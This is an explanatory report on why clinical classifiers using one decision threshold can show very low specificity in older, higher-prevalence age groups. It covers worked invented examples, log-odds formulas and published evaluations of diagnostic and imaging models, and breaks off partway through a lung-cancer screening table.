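# Low specificity in under-represented age groups: how prevalence and threshold choice interact in clinical classifiers

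## What a decision threshold does, and what can go wrong for one age group

A clinical classifier is a program or formula that uses information about a patient, such as a scan or health record, to estimate whether the patient has a particular condition. Hospitals and health services use classifiers to decide whom to examine further or treat. Most classifiers give each patient a number, then use a cut-off to turn that number into a yes or a no. A cut-off that works well for most patients can work badly for one age group. Typically, the classifier flags nearly everyone in the oldest group who is ill, but also most of those who are not. Evaluators can easily miss this problem because the combined figures for all ages may look good.

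### The terms

The examples come from ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) worked through its results for 894 women in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

In this report, a *score* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a patient has the condition. For example, an ADNEX score of 20% means an estimated one in five chance that a woman's tumour is malignant. The *decision threshold* is the score at or above which the classifier flags a patient. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, and a woman who scores at or above it becomes a candidate for more extensive surgery.

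The choice of threshold depends on a judgement about harm. A surgeon who works with a 10% threshold accepts up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. At 5% the surgeon accepts up to 19, and at 40% up to three for every two cancers. Clinicians asked in different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours (true positives) and missed 20 (false negatives). It cleared 296 women with benign tumours (true negatives) and flagged the other 164 (false positives). *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. The *false positive rate* is one minus specificity, here 36%. A threshold's *operating point* in a given group is the sensitivity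 and specificity it produces there. Raising the threshold flags fewer people, so specificity goes up and sensitivity comes down.

*Prevalence* is the share of a group that has the condition, here 434 of the 894 women (49%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578 (72%). Sensitivity is calculated among people with the condition and specificity among people without it, but the clinician doesn't know which group a patient is in when making the decision. Positive predictive value is calculated among flagged people, so the clinician can apply it directly to a flagged patient, but it depends heavily on prevalence. If ADNEX had the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where only 5% of tumours were malignant, its positive predictive value would be about 12%.

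Two further measures describe the scores themselves and need no threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then score above 1%, far below the 10% threshold. *Calibration* is agreement between scores and observed frequencies, so that about 20% of people scored 20% have the condition. Although ADNEX ranked the women well, it underestimated their risk overall, as they had 23% more malignant tumours than their scores added up to.

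### One threshold, two age groups

The following example is invented, to keep the numbers simple. A classifier scores 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 are younger and 1,000 older. The condition affects 10% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones. The model is calibrated in each group, its AUROC is 0.86 in each group, and the threshold is 10% for everyone. The patients then divide like this:

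| | Younger | Older | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| With the condition | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Without the condition | 8,100 | 500 | 8,600 |
| True positives | 696 | 493 | 1,189 |
| Missed | 204 | 7 | 211 |
| Correctly cleared | 6,264 | 119 | 6,383 |
| False alarms | 1,836 | 381 | 2,217 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 99% | 85% |
| Specificity | 77% | 24% | 74% |
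| Positive predictive value | 27% | 56% | 35% |

The threshold sorts the younger patients reasonably well but barely sorts the older ones. It flags 874 of the 1,000 older patients, including 381 of the 500 who do not have the condition. This is *specificity collapse*, in which one group has very low specificity at a shared threshold while its sensitivity stays high.

The model ranks older patients exactly as well as younger ones. But in a calibrated model the average score in a group equals the group's prevalence, so the older patients average 50%, and most of them score above a 10% threshold whether or not they have the condition. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, describe this effect more generally, noting that two groups with equal AUROC will differ in both sensitivity and false positive rate if one group's scores are higher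 overall. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will not, in general, have equal error rates in groups that differ in this way. Whether the 24% specificity is a mistake that someone should correct depends on how much a false alarm harms an older patient.

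Doctors have long known a version of this problem with the D-dimer blood test. D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down clots, and a level under a fixed cut-off of 500 μg/L helps to rule out a clot in the veins or lungs. But levels also rise with age in people who have no clot. *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including a pooled analysis of 12,497 patients in which specificity at the fixed cut-off fell from 66.8% in patients under 50 to 14.7% in those over 80. The test still caught nearly all the clots. The prevalences in the invented example are also plausible, since among patients whom doctors suspect of having a clot in the lung, about 12% of those under 40 have one, compared with 44% of those over 80.

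The same problem has occurred in a deployed classifier, which an NHS board in North West London commissioned to find people with undiagnosed high blood pressure. In *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding*, Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues (2026) checked its predictions against a year of later health records. Overall sensitivity was 62.7% and specificity was 60.7%, but the model flagged 96.2% of people aged 70 to 79. It left only 2,330 people of that age unflagged, while the records contained 24,075 who had had their blood pressure taken and received no diagnosis. Specificity at that age therefore cannot have been above 10%. This model is a less clear-cut example than the invented one because it also ranked patients weakly, with an AUROC of 0.67.

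### How the pooled figure hides the failure

Pooled specificity is an average over everyone without the condition, so each age group counts in proportion to its number of healthy people. In the example, healthy older people are 500 of 8,600, just under 6%. If the problem were completely fixed, raising specificity in the older group from 24% to 77%, the classifier would correctly clear another 268 people, but the pooled figure would rise only from 74% to 77%. The pooled figure would be 73% if specificity in the older group were zero and 79% if it were 100%, so a pooled figure of 74% gives almost no information about the older patients.

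Pooled sensitivity weights each age group by its share of the people who have the condition. Older people are 500 of those 1,400, or 36%, so their 99% sensitivity raises the pooled figure to 85%, well above the 77% for the other nine in ten patients. The older group barely lowers pooled specificity. A classifier that ignored older patients' data and flagged all of them would have a pooled sensitivity of 85% and a pooled specificity of 73%, both within about a point of the actual classifier's figures.

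The older group's small size hides the failure but does not cause it. If the clinic had seen 5,000 older and 5,000 younger patients, specificity among the older patients would still be 24%, but pooled specificity would drop to 58% and someone would probably ask why.

A classifier can have high specificity on average and very low specificity in one subgroup. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, a model trained to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its specificity was 0.94 on the whole test set of 22,281 images. When an algorithm sorted the images into 15 clusters, one cluster had a specificity of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 0.98. That cluster was not an age group, and the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, so it tended to put high-scoring images together. Splitting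 the images at age 60 showed a much smaller gap in specificity, 0.95 against 0.92.

### Why another measure gives the opposite impression

A flag from the classifier in the example is less informative for older patients, even though its positive predictive value is higher for them. Of the older people it flags, 56% have the condition, against 27% of the younger ones. But a flag raises an older patient's probability of having the condition only from 50%, the prevalence in that group, to 56%, while it raises a younger patient's from 10% to 27%.

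The same reversal appears in real evaluations. Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, tested a model that detects obstructed airways on chest X-rays, using one cut-off for all ages. Specificity was 0.92 at ages 18 to 44 and 0.60 at ages 65 to 74, but positive predictive value was higher in the older group, at 0.72 compared with 0.46. The 0.46 is a rough estimate because only 55 examinations in the younger group showed obstruction. Prevalence was 18% in the younger group and 58% in the older group.

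Positive predictive value can be higher in an age group even when the model ranks its patients less accurately. In one of the two mammography datasets in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), AUROC was lower for participants under 40 than for those aged 70 to 79, but positive predictive value was higher. In that dataset, 28% of participants under 40 had cancer, compared with 2% to 5% in the older age bands, possibly because the dataset included many high-risk younger women.

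Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a classifier labels correctly, can also mislead. In the running example it is 76%. A classifier that labelled all 10,000 patients as disease-free would reach 86% but miss everyone who is ill. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives the same warning for rare conditions, and adds that measures tied to one threshold, such as sensitivity and specificity, provide no information about calibration.

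### What "under-represented" can mean

"Under-represented" covers two situations that evaluators should distinguish. The simpler one is a shortage of patients of a certain age. In PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, most patients are over 65, and people under 40 make up only 6.3% of the cases analysed in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer then has few young patients to train a model on, and pooled measures give that age group little weight.

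The other situation is a shortage of healthy people in an age group, which can occur even when the group is large. In MIMIC-CXR, another public X-ray collection, patients aged 60 and over supply 59% of the training images. Yet *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the label "No Finding" is 17 percentage points less common among them than among younger patients. This shortage is the one that matters for specificity, which is calculated only from healthy people, and a table of patient numbers by age will not show it. The older group in the running example has both shortages, with 10% of the patients and 6% of the healthy ones.

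Sometimes nobody outside the company can check either number. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* cites a figure that 81.6% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came without the ages of the study participants. It also notes that the public datasets include almost no children.

The pattern can also reverse, with low sensitivity in a group where the condition is rare. The North West London model flagged 17 of 485,253 people aged 30 to 39, although 2.2% of those whose status could be determined from the records had high blood pressure. In *Comp2Comp* (2026), a test of FDA-cleared software that reads bone density from CT scans, sensitivity was lowest and specificity highest in the youngest patients, as one would expect for a condition that becomes more common with age.

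## Why specificity falls where the condition is more common

Specificity counts only people without the condition, so prevalence does not enter its definition. If specificity at a common threshold is lower in one group than in another, a larger share of the healthy people in that group must be scoring above the threshold. Prevalence can therefore affect specificity only through healthy people's scores. Clinicians often learn that prevalence changes a test's predictive values but not its sensitivity and specificity, which overlooks this possibility. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" and sets the exceptions aside as an advanced topic.

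In practice, specificity often varies with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. Sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about a third of them, and specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. The two age groups in the running example differ in prevalence by 40 points, so that rate would lower specificity by 4 to 20 points, far less than the 53 in the example. Specificity does not always fall, however. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) modelled populations that differed in how common three groups of causes were. Sensitivity and specificity changed with prevalence in every scenario, and could move either way. In one scenario the predictive values stayed constant, the reverse of the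 textbook rule.

An evaluator has to ask how a difference in prevalence, or something that comes with it, affects the scores of healthy people. For age, this can happen in four main ways, and several can apply to the same classifier.

### When the model uses age

The effect is easiest to see in odds, which compare the number of people with the condition to the number without it. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds before the examination by the strength of the findings. A finding three times as common in ill people as in healthy people triples the odds.

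A calibrated model that uses age in effect starts each patient from the odds of the condition in their age group. In the running example, younger patients start at 1 to 9, which is exactly the 10% threshold, so any findings that are reassuring on balance take them below it. Older patients start at 1 to 1 and fall below the threshold only if their findings cut the odds more than ninefold. Most healthy people's findings are not that reassuring.

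To calculate how many do, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds of the score = log-odds of the group's prevalence + evidence from the patient

Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) write Bayes' rule in terms of log-odds in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −2.2 for 10% and 0 for 50%. Evidence is positive when the findings point towards the condition and negative when they point away from it.

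Suppose that the evidence among healthy people follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation d. If the evidence is calibrated, this also determines the curve for ill people. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, prove this for software that recognises voices. By definition, calibrated evidence of x must be eˣ times as common among ill people as among healthy ones. Multiplying the healthy curve by eˣ gives another bell curve with the same standard deviation, centred d² higher. This new curve adds up to 100% of ill people only if the healthy curve is centred on −d²/2, so the curve for ill people is centred on +d²/2.

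The two centres lie d standard deviations apart, so d alone now describes how well the model separates ill people from healthy ones. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) show in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* that in this case AUROC = Φ(d/√2), whatever share of people have the condition. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

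The model clears a healthy person when logit p plus that person's evidence is less than logit t, where p is the prevalence in the group and t is the threshold. It flags an ill person when the sum is at least logit t. That gives:

specificity = Φ((logit t − logit p + d²/2) / d)

sensitivity = Φ((logit p − logit t + d²/2) / d)

Prevalence appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so a rise in prevalence pushes specificity down and sensitivity up.

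The running example uses d = 1.5, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.06), or 0.86. For younger patients, the prevalence equals the threshold, so the two logits cancel and sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.75), or 77%. For older patients, logit p is 0, so specificity is Φ((−2.2 + 1.125)/1.5) = Φ(−0.71), or 24%, and sensitivity is Φ((2.2 + 1.125)/1.5) = Φ(2.21), or 99%. The earlier table lists these figures.

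The formulas also show what happens at other prevalences and with a better model. The threshold is 10% throughout:

| Prevalence in the group | Sensitivity, AUROC 0.86 | Specificity, AUROC 0.86 | Sensitivity, AUROC 0.96 | Specificity, AUROC 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 89% | 83% | 94% |
| 10% | 77% | 77% | 89% | 89% |
| 20% | 90% | 58% | 94% | 82% |
| 30% | 95% | 44% | 96% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% | 24% | 98% | 64% |

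Specificity still falls when a model ranks patients well, but it falls much further when the model ranks them poorly, because a weak model rarely produces evidence strong enough to outweigh a high prevalence. With an AUROC of 0.67 and a prevalence of 50%, the model would classify fewer than one healthy person in a thousand as negative. The North West London blood-pressure model, which flagged nearly everyone in their seventies, ranked patients about this poorly.

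Specificity can drop a lot even when prevalence is below 50%. Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) appears in 17.2% of MIMIC-CXR images from younger patients and 29.8% of images from patients aged 60 and over, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis*. For a calibrated model with d = 1.5 and a 10% threshold, that difference in prevalence alone would lower specificity from 63% to 44%.

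A bell curve only approximates the distribution of real evidence, but the approximation can be good. Austin and Steyerberg applied their formulas to a model predicting death within 30 days in 9,298 heart-attack patients and got AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.855, close to the actual 0.853. The direction of the effect does not depend on the bell curve. If healthy people's evidence has the same distribution in two groups, whatever its shape, a calibrated model that uses group prevalence can't have higher specificity in the group with the higher prevalence.

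A model can also use age without having it as an input. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to find abnormalities on chest X-rays, then tried to predict patients' ages from the networks' internal features. The average error was 11.9 years for the effusion model, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to estimate age. The effusion model had picked up some information about age, though much less than the images contain.

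Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found age information in the internal features of models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. Among their chest X-ray models for the label "No Finding", the ones with more age information had larger gaps in error rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100 (correlation of 0.82).

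That correlation does not prove that age information causes the gaps, and in one case Brown and colleagues studied, it apparently did not. Their skin model missed acne more often in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, and the model's features contained a lot of information about age. But when the researchers increased or reduced that information, the gap did not change consistently.

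### When the model has no access to age

Suppose the developer leaves age out, the other inputs contain no information about it, and the condition looks the same at every age. The model then has to use the pooled prevalence, 14% in the running example, as everyone's prior probability. The formulas give a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 69% in both age groups. Specificity no longer falls where the condition is more common, and an evaluator who compares error rates by age would find nothing wrong.

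Without age, however, the model's scores are wrong for both groups. An older patient who scores 10% has a 41% chance of having the condition, while a younger patient with the same score has a 7% chance. The model misses 79 of the 500 older people who are ill, compared with 7 for the model that uses age, but it raises fewer false alarms among older people (155 instead of 381). Among younger people, it misses fewer who are ill (142 instead of 204) but raises more false alarms (2,512 instead of 1,836). Its error rates are equal across age groups, but over all 10,000 patients it misses 10 more ill people and raises about 450 more false alarms than the model that uses age.

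It still flags a larger share of older people (58%) than of younger people (36%). *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the share flagged rises linearly with prevalence. The slope is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, here 84% minus 31%, so each ten-point rise in prevalence adds about five points to the share flagged.

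Some developers try to remove demographic information from a model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The first requires the model's internal features to have the same distribution in every group. The model must then flag the same share of each group, even if one group has far more illness. If prevalence is 10% in one group and 50% in another, the shares of patients the model mislabels in the two groups must add up to at least 40%, however good the model is. The second requires the features to have the same distribution across groups among ill people and, separately, among healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity are then equal across groups, but when prevalence differs, the scores cannot be calibrated in each group except in special cases.

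Parikh and colleagues also trained models both ways on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. An ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.28 in error rates between demographic groups. Matching the features overall lowered AUROC to 0.79 and widened the gap to 0.40. Matching them separately among people with and without the outcome narrowed the gap to 0.08 and kept AUROC at 0.86, but the measured calibration gap between the groups rose from 0.02 to 0.15. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off with age: among their "No Finding" models, those with smaller age gaps in error rates tended to have larger age gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

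Removing age information from a model can also fail when the test patients' ages differ from those in training. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. By their measure, an ordinary model's true and false positive rates changed by 32% per decade of age. Penalising the model for carrying age information cut this to 22% when the training and test patients had similar ages, but the figure was 32% again when they trained on mostly younger patients and tested on mostly older ones.

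### A screening model that used sex but not cultural group

A study of autism screening shows how a single threshold affects groups with different prevalence, though these are not age groups. Amit, Bilu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*, used records from Israeli child health clinics to predict which children would receive state support for autism. One of their models used developmental milestones, the child's sex, and the mother's age and education. They evaluated it on 57,190 children at 24 months of age, with one threshold set to give an overall specificity of 95%.

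| Group | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity, common threshold | Specificity, common threshold | Sensitivity, group's own threshold at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 4.1% | 0.79 | 49.7% | 91.6% | 42.5% |
| Girls | 1.3% | 0.83 | 29.6% | 98.4% | 47.7% |
| Jewish children | 3.4% | 0.83 | 47.9% | 94.3% | 46.0% |
| Arab children | 1.2% | 0.82 | 36.0% | 97.2% | 43.2% |

At the common threshold, the model flagged half of the boys with autism and fewer than a third of the girls with autism, although it was slightly better at ranking girls with autism above girls without it than at doing the same for boys. It also flagged 8.4% of boys without autism and 1.6% of girls without it. Results for children born somewhat early, who had a prevalence of 4.0%, were similar to those for boys, with 51.8% sensitivity and 92.1% specificity. Amit and colleagues concluded that group-specific thresholds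 were preferable.

The log-odds formulas come close to these results. Using the AUROC and prevalence for each sex and an assumed threshold of 8%, chosen here to fit the data, they predict 48% sensitivity and 88% specificity for boys, and 23% sensitivity and 98% specificity for girls.

Autism was about three times as common in boys as in girls, and nearly three times as common in Jewish children as in Arab children. Yet specificity differed by 6.8 points between the sexes and by only 2.9 points between the cultural groups. One plausible reason is that the model had the child's sex as an input but had only indirect information about cultural group, such as the mother's education. Amit and colleagues also caution that the recorded prevalences may partly reflect differences in awareness, stigma and access to services.

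### When healthy older people resemble patients

Specificity can also fall sharply in an older group whose prevalence is no higher, because ageing changes the body in ways that can look like disease, as with the D-dimer test. Other illnesses can have the same effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, may also be high in people with kidney failure or high pressure in the lung arteries.

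Suppose that prevalence is 10% in both age groups of the running example, but the evidence for every older person, ill or healthy, is one standard deviation higher than it should be. Specificity in the older group falls from 77% to 40%, and sensitivity rises to 96%. AUROC stays at 0.86 because the shift is the same for ill and healthy people. The operating point looks much like one that higher prevalence would produce, but the scores are too high. An older patient who scores 10% has a real risk of 2.4%, and one whose real risk is 10% scores 33%. Positive predictive value is 15% in the older group, compared with 27% among younger patients. When higher prevalence caused the fall in specificity, the older group's positive predictive value was 56%.

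If the evidence moved up only for healthy older people, specificity would still fall to 40%, but sensitivity would stay at 77% and AUROC in the older group would drop to 0.64. *Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Using Overnight Pulse Oximetry*, a meta-analysis of AI tools that diagnose interrupted breathing during sleep, reports a similar pattern. Specificity was lower in studies with higher prevalence, while sensitivity stayed at about 91%. Participants' average age was not associated with either measure, so the result supports an effect of prevalence but provides little evidence about age.

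When doctors define a condition by a cut-off, unaffected people tend to resemble affected people more closely in groups where the condition is more common. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain this with a simulated trait, such as fasting blood glucose, where a true level of 7.0 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes. A test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people whose true level is close to the cut-off. If a group's average level rises, more people cross the cut-off, and those still below it are on average closer to it, so the test wrongly flags a larger share of them. In the simulation, raising the average reduced specificity and increased sensitivity, and each varied by about 30% over the range of prevalences.

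Sensitivity and specificity depended on how people were distributed in the population as well as on prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when most people were spread around a single average. When the population divided into a clearly healthy group and a clearly ill one, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. High blood pressure is diagnosed by a cut-off, so some of the older people whom the North West London model wrongly flagged may have had pressures just below the diagnostic limit.

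A model that has access to age, and enough older patients to learn from, can correct for an upward shift in those patients' evidence. In the example above, subtracting the shift would bring the older group's specificity back to 77%. More data would not help in the same way when higher prevalence causes the low specificity, because the scores are already correct.

Kurian and colleagues measured their models' average prediction error on X-rays after one pass through the training data. The error rose almost linearly with age for patients without the disease and fell with age for patients with it. Among patients without the disease, older ones were therefore harder to classify. This could be because their images resemble disease, because the models were using age as a clue, or both, and the X-ray evidence does not cleanly separate the two causes.

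### Which measures stay equal

Pfohl and colleagues sort the ways groups can differ into a few types, according to what causes what. Their results concern the best possible model, which gives the true probability of the condition given the information it has. The table applies their scheme to age groups.

| Type of difference | What differs between age groups | Equal across ages if the model lacks age | Equal across ages if the model uses age |
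|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Prevalence. Ill people look the same at every age, and so do healthy people | Sensitivity and specificity | Calibration |
| Presentation shift | How ill or healthy people look. Prevalence is the same | Neither | Calibration |
| Covariate shift | How common each set of findings is. The same findings carry the same risk at every age | Calibration | Calibration |

Here "calibration" means that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of disease in every age group. Each entry lists only the measures that the type of difference guarantees will be equal, so other measures may also happen to be equal.

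The older group in the running example is a case of label shift. A model that uses age stays calibrated in this group, but its specificity drops sharply. A model without age has equal error rates across age groups, but its scores are miscalibrated. AUROC within each age group is the same for both models, because using age only adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in a group, which doesn't change their order. If healthy older people resemble patients, there is presentation shift, and leaving age out of the model guarantees neither equal error rates nor equal calibration.

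Covariate shift is different because age adds no information about risk once the model has the other findings. Suppose smoking history and lung function completely determined the risk of a disease. Older people might have worse values on average, but two people with the same values would face the same risk at any age. Leaving age out of the model would then not make its predictions less accurate, but specificity would still generally differ between age groups, because a larger share of healthy older people than of healthy younger people would have high-risk values.

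If almost any chest X-ray revealed whether the patient was under 40 or over 80, a model without age as an input would behave like one that had it, whatever caused the groups to differ. It would be calibrated in each group, and its error rates would generally differ between them. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary disease models fall somewhere between this case and having no information about age, because their features contained only part of the age information in the images.

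Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data. Their label-shift simulation had prevalences of 50% and 10%, the same as the running example. Models without group membership were miscalibrated within the groups, and adding it corrected this. Across the simulations where group membership was informative, adding it often raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, or the reverse, but net benefit improved. (Net benefit counts true positives minus false positives, with each false positive weighted by the harm that the threshold implies.)

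Real age groups usually differ in more than one way, which Pfohl and colleagues call complex shift. In that case, only calibration is guaranteed, and only if the model uses age as well as possible. They also propose weighted comparisons that can help an evaluator identify the type of difference.

### When the development data are thin

The scheme assumes a very good model and data that represent the patients who will use the tool. A model trained on few healthy older people may fall well short of these assumptions, and its specificity can then be lower than prevalence alone would explain.

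If half of the healthy older people in the running example were missing from the training data, the model would learn that 67% of older people have the condition, when the true figure is 50%. At the 10% threshold, specificity in the older group would fall from 24% to 12%. Sensitivity would hardly change, so an evaluator checking only for missed cases would not notice the error. A hospital dataset could cause this error in a tool meant for general practice, where older people are healthier.

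Brown and colleagues deliberately created a similar problem. In their original X-ray collection, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without. They widened this difference to 11.2 years by removing some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one. They also made a balanced version with no age difference. Among models whose features contained similar amounts of age information, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the data with the 11.2-year difference.

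AUROC was higher with the altered data (0.90) than with the original or balanced data (both 0.88), because age had become a more useful clue. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the model with the largest differences between ages.

Class weighting can also reduce specificity. When a condition is rare, developers often give ill patients more weight in training so that the model does not label everyone healthy. If the 14% of patients who are ill count as much in total as the 86% who are not, the odds implied by every score rise about sixfold. A 10% threshold on these scores is then equivalent to a 1.8% threshold on calibrated ones, and specificity would be 32% in the younger group and 3% in the older group. Recalibration can correct this, but only if someone notices that the scores no longer represent probabilities.

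How a developer chooses the threshold can have a similar effect. Many developers choose the threshold that reaches a target for pooled sensitivity, which depends mostly on the group with the most ill people. In the running example that is the younger group, where the model also misses far more ill people. To raise pooled sensitivity from 85% to 90%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 6.8%. The model would then find 67 more ill patients in the younger group but only about four more in the older group, where it was already finding 493 of 500. It would also clear only 80 healthy older people instead of 119, leaving specificity in that group at 16%.

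## How large the differences between age groups are

In the running example, specificity is 53 percentage points lower in older patients than in younger ones. Studies of real models report gaps from about 3 points to more than 40. The size of the gap depends on the disease, the model, the threshold the researchers chose, and how widely their patients' ages varied.

### One method applied to 133 imaging models

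The broadest evidence comes from Lotfinia and colleagues, who tested 133 models on more than 700,000 images from 10 public datasets. Of the models, 117 each detect one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Eight detect cancer in images of skin lesions, and eight detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in images of the retina. Each model is a simple statistical classifier whose inputs are features from one of 13 publicly available image networks and don't include the patient's age. For each model, the researchers found the threshold that caught 80% of the positive images in a validation set and applied it to every patient in a separate test set.

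They sorted the test patients into four age bands (under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or older) and measured the gap between the bands with the highest and lowest values. Some gap will appear by chance even if a model works equally well at every age. To estimate how large that gap would be, they randomly resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together because treating images as independent makes chance differences look real. They counted a gap as significant only if it was clearly larger than chance would produce.

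The table shows the results for the 117 chest X-ray models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital:

| Patients grouped by | Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | Models with a significant gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 116 | 64 |
| Type of insurance | 116 | 59 |
| Race | 114 | 0 |
| Sex | at least 101 | 0 |

The false positive rate varied with both race and age in nearly every model, but only age also affected how well models separated ill from healthy patients. The racial differences look like a shift in scores. In one of the two hospitals that recorded race, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. More than half of the models separated ill from healthy patients less well in some age bands than in others, and moving a threshold cannot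 change that.

The contrast between age and race may be less sharp than it looks in the table. The smallest age band in the chest X-ray test sets had 4,997 patients and the smallest racial group had 552, so the statistical test could detect smaller AUROC gaps by age than by race. It would typically have missed racial gaps below about 0.07.

The gaps between insurance types mostly reflected differences in age. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, but 28% of those from people on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. When the researchers compared insurance types within the same age band and hospital, the number of models with a significant gap in false positive rate fell from 116 to 18, and no gap in AUROC was significant.

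The gaps by age were widest outside chest X-rays. In the median skin model, the age band with the most false alarms had 32 more per 100 cancer-free images than the band with the fewest. In the median retinal model, the difference was 42 per 100. Because a false-alarm rate can't be below zero, a skin model with the median gap has a specificity of at most 68% in its worst band, and a retinal model at most 58%.

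Lotfinia and colleagues do not say which age band had the worst results. It was most likely the oldest, because skin cancer and glaucoma both become more common with age, but this is an inference. None of the AUROC gaps between age bands in the skin and retinal models was significant. This is only weak evidence that the models rank patients equally well at all ages, because the retinal test set, for example, included only 268 people aged 80 or over.

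Even skin and retinal classifiers built on a network with random, untrained weights had significant gaps between age groups in sensitivity and false positive rate. Those classifiers had no other significant gaps.

Published studies also show differences between patient groups more often in error rates than in ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues re-analysed nine studies that reported results by age or other patient characteristics. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were larger than chance would explain, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUROC.

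### Lung cancer screening

Age groups can differ even within a much narrower age range. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) compared three models that estimate lung cancer risk from CT scans. Venkadesh21 and Sybil are neural networks that read the scan. PanCan2b is a formula that combines findings on the scan with facts about the person, including age. The test data were 5,911 scans, 581 of them with cancer, from 3,492 people in a US screening trial of heavy smokers aged 55 to 74.

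The researchers split the participants at the median age of 61 and tried three thresholds for each model. The first gave a sensitivity of 90% over all ages, and the second gave a specificity of 90% over all ages. The third was a risk of 6%, the level of PanCan2b at which one screening protocol recommends another scan after three months. In each cell below, the first figure is for people aged 61 or under and the second is for people over 61:

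| Model | AUROC | Specificity at 90% overall sensitivity | Specificity at 90% overall specificity | Specificity at 6% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | 0.90, 0.88 | 70%, 64% | 92%, 88% | 73%, 67% |
| Sybil | 0.85, 0.84 | 57%, 45% | 92%, 89% | 92%, 89% |
| PanCan2b | 0.81, 0.76 | 51%, 39% | 93%, 88% | 79%, 69% |

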